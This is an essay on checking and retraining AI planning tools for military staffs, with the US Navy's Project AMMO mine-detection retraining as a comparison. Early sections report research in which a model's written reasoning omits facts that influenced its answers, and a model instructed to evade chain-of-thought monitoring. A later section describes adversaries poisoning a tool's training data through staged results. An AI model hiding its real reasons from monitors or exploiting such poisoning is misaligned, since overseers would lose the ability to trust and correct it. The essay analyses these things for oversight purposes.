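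The strongest counter-evidence comes from medical diagnosis. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) asked a small model to choose among ten conditions based on descriptions of thyroid patients. They then removed one fact about the patient and compared large samples of answers with and without it. They separately examined cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right answer without writing out its reasoning.

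In those cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never used either fact. The model needed to reason in writing to reach the diagnosis, but the two facts could influence that reasoning without appearing in it. Bürger and colleagues studied only models with up to 31 billion parameters, on harmless tasks, so larger models might behave differently.

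METR's clues contained a calculation that the model had to carry out, whereas the patient's sex was one influence among many. A plan for a river crossing involves both kinds of influence. If the model needs to write out its timetable, its reasoning will probably show the arithmetic. But a tendency to favour bridges, learned from military histories, could affect the choice of site without appearing in the reasoning at all. Staff therefore have more reason to trust the timetable than the model's stated reason for choosing the site.

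The newest models also need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, which a planning staff would not normally do. Still, METR's reassuring figures describe models from 2025, and an army that adopts each new model within weeks can't assume that those figures apply to newer ones.

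### Reading internal activity

Engineers with access to the model can look for influences that its stated reasons omit. One tool, the Jacobian lens, translates activity in the network's middle layers into words for the concepts represented there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar patterns of activity and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, this version picked up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they present the work as preliminary.

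Suppose such a tool shows "division commander" and "preference" while the model is writing about speed. The engineers would have a lead that they could not get from the rationale, but not proof that the preference decided the plan, since a network can represent a fact without that fact affecting its output. To test this, they would have to suppress the activity that represents the preference and see whether the plan changed.

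According to Lindsey's update, Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult, and now concentrates on safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Tools that turn a model's internal activity into text are among the more successful results, and Anthropic bases monitors of its deployed models on them. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

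A brigade that rents a closed model can't run these tools. Its army would have to rely on the vendor or negotiate access for its own engineers. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give governments and other qualified outsiders the raw chain of thought and relevant details of the model's design. That would help an army's testers more than the staff on duty, who need checks they can run by typing prompts.

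### The bridge is down

The staff can change one assumption in the brief, generate the plan again several times and check whether the plan changes in ways that fit the reasons the model first gave. This works much like a contrastive explanation, except that a language model isn't guaranteed to produce the best plan under the new condition.

Suppose the tool writes ten plans from the original brief, and all ten send the tanks over the bridge. The rationales give two reasons: the bridge is the fastest route, and the current at the bend is too strong for rafts carrying tanks. Before going further, the staff writes down what should happen if the second reason drove the plans. Without the bridge, the tool should report that the tanks can't cross tonight or that they need other equipment.

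An officer changes one line to "The road bridge is down" and generates ten more plans with the same model version and settings.

| What the new plans do | Number of plans | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Put the tanks on rafts at the bend | 7 | The current was not a firm limit on the tool's plans |
| Keep the tanks on the near bank because of the current | 1 | This fits the reason first given |
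| Still send the tanks over the bridge | 2 | The changed line had no effect, perhaps because another passage still describes the bridge as open |

The seven raft plans don't prove that the original reason was false. A human planner might also accept a dangerous current if there were no other way across. But if the new rationales describe the current as "manageable", the tool has produced two incompatible descriptions of the same river on the same night. The commander can see this without knowing anything about language models, and can send an engineer to measure the current.

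A plan that changes as expected is weaker evidence for the tool's stated reason than it seems. If the tool chose the bridge because the brief mentioned it first, it would also switch to the bend when the bridge was down. The staff can test for this by listing the bend first and changing nothing else. The plan should stay the same if the tool chose the bridge for speed, but change if the tool prefers whichever option comes first.

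### How far the check can go

Random variation makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose the tool uses the bridge in 16 of 20 plans when the brief puts the enemy's tank reserve three hours away, and in 12 of 20 when the brief puts it ninety minutes away. Bürger and colleagues would subtract the second rate from the first and divide the difference by the first, which gives (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 25%. This would mean that at least four of the 16 bridge plans depended on the three-hour figure.

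With only 20 plans per version, however, a difference of four could easily be chance. The same rates in 200 plans per version would be convincing, but they still wouldn't show which of the bridge plans had depended on the figure. Bürger and colleagues stress that their method describes a large set of answers and can't establish why the model gave any particular one, which is what a commander judging a single plan needs to know.

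The plans are easy to generate but take time to read. Testing five assumptions one at a time requires 60 plans, ten for each assumption and ten for the original brief. At three minutes per plan, an officer would need three hours to read them. Software could extract the crossing sites and timings from structured orders, leaving only the rationales to read. For comparison, Bürger and colleagues used about 5,000 hours of processor time for their experiments.

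As with feature importance, changing one assumption at a time can miss effects that depend on a second assumption. Five assumptions that can each be true or false have 32 combinations, and ten plans for each would take an officer 16 hours to read. A staff would have to pick a few combinations that its engineers consider plausible, such as high water together with a weakened bridge.

An assumption may appear in several lines of the brief. If the staff edit one line to say that the bridge is unusable, but the division's order still says that the second brigade will use it at dawn, the brief contradicts itself, and the tool may be responding to the contradiction. The staff should change every line that depends on the bridge. Editing the brief also can't test an assumption that nobody has thought of, such as that the forest has no unmapped tracks.

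### Citations and solvers

The staff could instead require the tool to cite a document and paragraph for every fact in its rationale. An officer could then open the engineers' survey and find that it predates the flood, which regenerating plans would not reveal. A citation to a document or paragraph that doesn't exist may expose an invented fact. Citations help the staff check whether a reason is true, but the survey may support the load limit and still have played no part in the choice of the bridge. The staff can test whether a reason affected the choice by changing the brief.

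A separate solver, a program that calculates with explicit rules, can check whether the plan is possible. Suppose a plan moves 28 tanks on four rafts that carry one tank each, and every round trip takes 20 minutes. Each raft must make seven trips, which takes 140 minutes, so a crossing that starts at 3:10 can't end before 5:30. The solver would reject a plan that has the crossing end at 4:30. It could also reject a 90-kilometre route for tanks that burn four litres per kilometre and have 300 litres left, or a mortar mission against a target that is out of range.

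The solver's answer is reliable only if the figures it receives are correct. If the brief lists three working rafts but the language model enters four, the solver will confirm the wrong timetable. Three rafts need ten trips, or 200 minutes, so the last tank would land at half past six, after the deadline. An officer should therefore compare the solver's inputs with the brief.

A solver can also produce an answer itself, as well as check a finished plan. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into program code or logical statements, which a solver then runs to get the answer. The code or statements faithfully explain how the solver got from its inputs to its answer, because they are what it ran. The method works for fuel, timing and range, but not for questions that nobody can write as code, such as whether the enemy commander will believe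 a feint.

In the bridge example, the solver could settle the argument about the current. If the river gauge reads 1.8 metres per second and rafts carrying tanks are safe only up to 1.5, all seven raft plans fail. The tool's original reason for avoiding the bend would then have been true, yet the tool still sent the tanks there once the bridge was gone.

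## Project AMMO, and the harder task of retraining a planning tool

An officer who finds that the tool has put tanks on rafts in too strong a current can throw out those seven plans, but the model stays the same and may repeat the mistake at the next river. Gallitelli therefore wants armed forces to collect feedback from the field and train later versions on it. The US Navy already does this with software that recognises sea mines, in a programme called Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), which has cut update times from months to days. A planning tool would be much harder to retrain, mainly because a staff rarely finds out whether the tool's advice was right.

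### How the Navy retrains a mine-detection model

The Navy's underwater drones scan the seabed with sonar and cameras, and a recognition model picks out objects that might be mines. A model that works in one sea may fail in another. In a quote published by Latent AI, one of the programme's contractors, Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology) describes how different the seabed looks in the Red Sea and off Hawaii. Enemies also change their mines, and a model reliably recognises only the shapes in its training data, according to SeeByte's *Artificial Intelligence in the Underwater Battlespace*, a white paper by a company that builds such models. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, explains that marine life near coasts adds clutter that makes targets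 harder to pick out.

In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit hired five companies to build tools for tracking, changing and redeploying the models. ExecutiveBiz names them as Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. SeeByte, Northrop Grumman and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory are among those that develop the models themselves. An update has six steps:

1. Developers monitor the model in use. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* describes software that alerts them when new images differ from the training data. It also helps them find out why the model misread an image, such as a sonar picture of a plane that it classified as a ship.
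2. Crews recover the drone's recordings and send them to the developers.
3. People label the objects in the images as mines or harmless clutter. Arize AI's tool speeds this up by grouping similar images, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai*.
4. Developers retrain the model and keep a record of each attempt.
5. Testers check the new model's performance. Slides by Captain Cameron Chen (2025) of the Navy also list "model lineage", a record of where each model came from.
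6. Engineers adapt the model to the drone's small computer and load it. Latent AI says its software cut power use by 20% and made the model four times faster.

The labels are usually human judgements. In *Deep transfer learning across targets and sensors with SAS data*, Williams calls a set of hand-labelled sonar images "operator truth". If an operator mislabels a fishing trap as a mine, the retrained model will learn the mistake.

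### Different starting points for the same gain

The Navy tried the whole process at an exercise in autumn 2023. It collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that an update took a few days instead of six months, a 97% reduction.

The vendors quote other figures. In the table, the June 2024 row comes from a press release by Domino Data Lab (2024) and the August 2026 row from the company's *Mean time to effect* (2026). The percentages in those two rows are calculated from the times.

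| Account | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 exercise | 6 months per update | A few days | 97% |
| Domino, June 2024 | 12 months to retrain, 6 months to deploy | 2 weeks for each | 96% and 92% |
| Domino, August 2026 | 12 months to retrain, 6 months to deploy | 6 days for each | 98% and 97% |
| Latent AI | 6 months per update | A few days | "97%" and "18x" |

Latent AI's two figures are inconsistent. A 97% cut would reduce six months to five or six days, but an update 18 times faster would take about ten days. Domino reports retraining and deployment times separately. If the two steps happen in sequence, its latest figures add up to 12 days, compared with the 18 months the Navy once needed.

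A sailor facing a new mine would want to know how soon after the first sighting the drones could recognise it. That depends partly on how fast the Navy can gather examples, and none of these figures clearly includes the time that takes. SeeByte's *ATR System* says a well-tuned model can require two to three thousand views of a target. Blanford and Williams, in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*, note that sonar training data are often scarce.

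The published accounts also leave out how much better the updated models are. Domino promises more accurate intelligence, and Fiddler AI says its tool helps developers improve accuracy, but neither gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Commodore Shaun Lieb, whose task force worked with the system, said only that the Navy had updated the models while "remaining confident in their performance" (Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*).

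The detection rate and the false alarm rate both matter. Suppose an old model finds 80 of 100 mines and raises 200 false alarms, while its replacement finds 90 mines and raises 900. If divers need half an hour to rule out each false alarm, they would spend 450 hours on false alarms with the new model and 100 with the old one, so a fleet short of time might prefer the old model.

### From the exercise to the Strait of Hormuz

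The programme has grown since the exercise. By June 2024 the vendors were receiving production contracts (Verdict, 2024). In April 2025 Domino won a further $16.5 million, and the work began to extend beyond mines (Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push*). A year later it won another contract, with a firm commitment of $16.6 million for the first year and a total of $99.7 million if the Navy takes up all four one-year options (Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026*, 2026). Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) put the contract's value at up to $100 million and linked it to the hunt for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

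Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Reuters that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week. In August Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, announced that American forces had cleared the strait's two main routes. Slayton (2026) reports in *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says* that Cooper credited divers, Navy SEALs and aircraft and did not say how many mines they had removed. The announcement therefore doesn't show whether AMMO's models found any.

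### What a diver can check

Drones with sonar searched the strait for suspicious objects, and divers could then approach a suspected mine and blow it up, according to Gulf News' *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz*, a summary of a Financial Times report. A diver up close can usually see what an object is, so the Navy can then correct the label and retrain the model on it.

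Divers reveal less about the mines a model misses, because nobody dives where the model raised no alarm. But the Navy can measure these misses too, by laying dummy mines in known places and counting how many the model finds.

Developers of a planning tool can't do the same with a river crossing, since nobody knows the best plan in advance and the brigade can try only one. The results may also come late. If the brigade holds the far bank at six, as ordered, but loses it two days later because the plan used up too much ammunition, it's unclear whether the developers should count that plan as a success.

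Military planning also provides few examples for retraining a model. A drone can photograph one dummy mine from hundreds of angles, but no army will carry out two thousand opposed river crossings to produce training data.

The enemy adapts in both cases, but a new type of mine takes time to build and lay, and the mines already in the water stay as they are. An enemy commander who has fallen for two feints at a bridge can ignore the third. If that happens, a model retrained on the first two crossings would recommend feints when they no longer work.

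### Forty plans carried out, sixty unknown

Suppose a tool has recommended 100 plans. Commanders carried out 40 of them and 30 succeeded, so the observed success rate is 75%. Nobody knows how the other 60 would have gone, so the tool's success rate over all 100 plans could be anywhere from 30%, if all 60 would have failed, to 90%, if all 60 would have succeeded.

The top of that range would fall to 75% if the rejected plans were no better on average than the accepted ones. That assumption could be wrong, because a staff that distrusts unfamiliar ideas may have rejected the best plans.

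The observed rate can also rise even if the tool has not improved. Suppose the ten failures make commanders more cautious. When the next version recommends 100 plans, they carry out only the 25 safest, and 20 succeed. The observed rate is now 80%, which a vendor could present as a gain of five points. Yet the rate for all 100 plans could be anything from 20% to 95%, so the army knows less about the new version than it did about the old one.

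The same arithmetic applies to 100 sonar alarms if divers inspect 40 and find 30 mines, but the Navy can send divers to the other 60. A brigade can't go back and try the plans it rejected, but it can estimate how many would have worked. It could draw 20 of the 60 rejected plans at random and play them in an exercise against a thinking opponent. If nine succeeded, the best estimate would be that 27 of the 60 would have succeeded, which puts the tool's overall success rate at (30 + 27)/100, or 57%. With only 20 plans, that estimate is rough, and it depends on how realistic the exercise is. The draw has to be random because officers would probably choose the plans they already half liked.

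### Edits, approvals and results

A planning tool can learn from three kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | When it arrives | What it may reflect besides the quality of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders' edits | Within minutes | One night's circumstances, or the commander's habits |
| Decisions to accept or reject | Within minutes | Trust in the tool, or a lack of time to check it |
| Battle results | After hours, days or months | Luck, the enemy's mistakes, or false reports |

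Edits contain the most detail. A commander who moves the boats from 3:10 to 3:40 gives developers more to work with than one who rejects the plan. But if the commander made the change because the engineers were late that night, a model trained on the edit may learn to start every crossing half an hour late. The tool could let commanders mark, with one click, whether a change applies only to this mission or to all similar ones.

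Edits can also train useful ideas out of a tool. If Air Force crews keep replacing a suggested satellite with the reconnaissance plane they know better, a retrained model will stop suggesting satellites. A plan may also go unedited because nobody read it.

Approvals are easy to collect in large numbers, but commanders who don't check the tool's plans will approve its mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 plans are faulty, and commanders examine half of the plans, including ten of the faulty ones, and find every fault in them. They reject those ten and approve the other 90, ten of which are faulty. Developers who use this record will train the model on half of the faulty plans as examples of good planning.

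Now suppose commanders grow used to the tool and examine only one plan in five. They catch four faulty plans and approve 96. The approval rate has risen from 90% to 96% although the plans are no better, and 16 of the 20 faulty plans now count as good. A tool retrained on such approvals learns to repeat what it already does, and commanders may check even less because the approval rate is rising.

Developers could avoid much of this by training only on approvals that followed a real check. The software could record whether the commander had opened the evidence, or had chosen a crossing site before seeing the tool's choice. Excluding the other approvals would leave far fewer examples, and officers might click through the evidence just to have a check recorded.

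Battle results don't depend on what the commander thought of the plan, but there are rarely enough of them to tell whether a new version of the tool is better. With 40 plans and a success rate of 75%, chance could move the observed rate by about 13 points either way. Developers would need about 1,100 results from each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement from 75% to 80%. They can learn more from each result by using an after-action review to find out why a plan failed, but 40 results would still be too few to reliably detect an improvement that small.

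### The body count in Vietnam

The people who report battle results may also have reasons to distort them. During the Vietnam War, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted a numerical measure of whether America was winning. Captured ground meant little in that war, so the number of enemy dead became a leading measure of progress. Gallitelli says units exaggerated enemy casualties and played down their own to please their superiors. In a later study by General Douglas Kinnard, only 2% of American commanders thought the body count measured success effectively.

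A retrained planning tool could inherit the same distortion. Under a rule like COA-GPT's, which adds ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and subtracts ten for each friendly unit lost, a brigade that destroyed five enemy units but reported nine would add 40 points to its plan's score. Hiding two of its own losses would add another 20. The retrained tool would then favour the plans of the units that exaggerated most. Collecting more reports would not help, because the errors all push the score in the same direction.

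Honest reporting would have fixed only part of the problem. Gallitelli points out that the body count could not measure how determined the Viet Cong were to keep fighting. Similarly, an accurate count of enemy losses at the river wouldn't show whether the second brigade could pass through by dawn, which was the purpose of the crossing.

An army could reduce both problems by asking the second brigade whether the road was open when it arrived. That brigade's officers have no reason to flatter the first brigade's plan, and they report on the result the commander wanted. For enemy losses, drone pictures examined by another headquarters would be more reliable than the unit's own count.

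### From a night's reports to a new version

Before anyone retrains the model, reviewers have to determine what caused each failure. If the crossing failed because the bridge survey predated the flood, the staff should correct the survey. A model retrained on that failure might learn to avoid sound bridges. The reviewers will need the provenance record to find the cause, and they should come from outside the unit that planned the crossing.

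They also have to consider whether the enemy wanted them to learn something false. Tampering with a model's training data is called data poisoning. Gallitelli cites research by the Swedish Defence Research Agency on how adversaries can do this, and wants permanent teams that attack an army's own AI tools to find such weaknesses.

An enemy might be able to mislead the tool without breaking into a computer. Suppose feints have worked in five of ten crossings. An enemy who knows that the tool learns from results could deliberately fall for the next five, at places that don't matter, raising the success rate of feints from 50% to 67% (ten of 15). The tool would then recommend a feint at an important crossing, and the enemy would be waiting at the bend.

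An enemy could try something similar with mines by scattering harmless objects of the same shape, but divers could expose the trick. For plans, reviewers might look for successes that did the enemy suspiciously little harm. Developers can also retrain the model several times, leaving out data from a different unit or region each time. If the tool stops favouring feints when they leave out one quiet sector, someone should look closely at what happened there.

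The next step is to test the new version on scenarios that developers kept out of its training. An average score is not enough. In this invented example, experienced planners judged how many of each version's plans are workable.

| Held-out scenarios | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 20 river crossings | 18 workable | 11 workable |
| 80 other missions | 62 workable | 75 workable |
| All 100 | 80 workable | 86 workable |

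The new version is better overall but much worse at planning river crossings. An army that looked only at the total score would release the update, but setting a minimum score for each type of mission would catch the problem. Testers also need to replace the scenarios from time to time, because developers who see the scores after every attempt will otherwise gradually adjust the model to those 100 cases.

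Even good tests miss some faults, so the army must be able to go back to the old version. To do this, it has to store the old model with its prompt, settings and reference data. A duty officer should be able to order the change without waiting for the vendor. Going back doesn't correct plans the faulty version has already produced, but a log of which version produced each plan would let headquarters find and recheck them, including any already in orders.

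Users also need a warning. Officers who worked with the old version in the table had learned that its crossing plans were usually sound and its other plans needed more checking. After the update, that experience would lead them to check the wrong plans. A notice that read "version 9, improved performance" would make this worse. A more useful notice would read "crossing plans are less reliable than before, so check the timings" and show an old and a new plan for the same river. Ideally, nobody would release a version that needed such a notice, but an army might accept one if the other improvements were urgent.

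### Retraining is not the only way to correct a tool

People often call any correction "retraining", including changes that leave the model's parameters alone.

| Change | Example | How to inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference data | Replace the load limit from before the flood | Compare the old and new entries |
| Prompt | Add "never put tanks on rafts when the current exceeds 1.5 metres per second" | Read the new instruction |
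| Retraining | Adjust the parameters using a year of crossings | Test the new version |

Many faults need only a change to the data or the prompt. An officer could write the rule about the current in a minute and delete it just as quickly. The rule would still need testing, because a language model may fail to follow an instruction or apply it too broadly, for example by never using rafts. Retraining makes more sense when the fault is hard to put into words, such as a general tendency to underestimate how long engineers need.

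People use the term "retraining" loosely, and US Army Cyber Command is an example. Since April 2026 its Task Force Lexington has been building AI agents to work alongside people who defend and attack computer networks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the command's leader, said in October that people check the agents' work every day and that "if there's retraining to be done, then the retraining occurs" (MeriTalk, 2026). He didn't specify whether this means giving the agents new parameters or new instructions.

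Either way, the command's approach is useful because it sets task by task what an agent may do alone, and for now a person remains involved in all of the work. Daily checks also produce better feedback than approvals given in passing, if the checkers have time to look properly. Some cyber tasks give quick results too, since a technician can often tell within hours whether an alert was real.

The war in Ukraine offers less guidance on planning tools. Gallitelli describes Russian and Ukrainian forces racing to improve AI for targeting and battlefield analysis, and cites Russian work on a command system that would generate battle plans and teach itself. This doesn't show that either army has retrained a planning tool on the results of its plans, or that such retraining improved the plans.

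### How often to update

The case for frequent updates is strongest with mines. If a new type appears and the old model can't recognise it, every day of delay endangers ships. The navy can use divers and dummy mines to check fairly quickly whether the new model is better.

The Navy wants speed more generally. Its July 2026 AI strategy introduced Mean Time to Effect, the time it takes to turn raw data into a result in the field, according to Domino's August account. ExecutiveBiz's *The Navy's AI Playbook* (2026) reports that the service's operations centres also already use AI to generate courses of action. If the Navy judged updates to those tools mainly by how fast they arrived, it could repeat part of McNamara's mistake, because speed doesn't show whether an update is any good.

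Retraining a planning tool every six days would produce about 60 versions a year. If commanders carried out 120 of its plans in that time, there would be about two results for each version. A version kept unchanged all year would have all 120 results, which is still few but enough to reveal a serious fault.

Freezing a model also carries risks. An enemy who captures enough orders may learn the patterns in the tool's plans, and a model trained before cheap drones became common may keep proposing routes that are now deadly. A headquarters that rents a commercial model may be unable to freeze it unless the contract requires the vendor to keep the old version running.

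A reasonable compromise would be to freeze the parameters during an operation but let staff correct the reference data daily and add a tested rule to the prompt when they find a dangerous fault. Meanwhile, the next version could receive the same briefs and write plans that nobody carries out. Officers could compare the two sets of plans each week and investigate the differences. They still wouldn't learn how the unused plans would have turned out, but they would know how the new version's plans differed before they had to rely on it.
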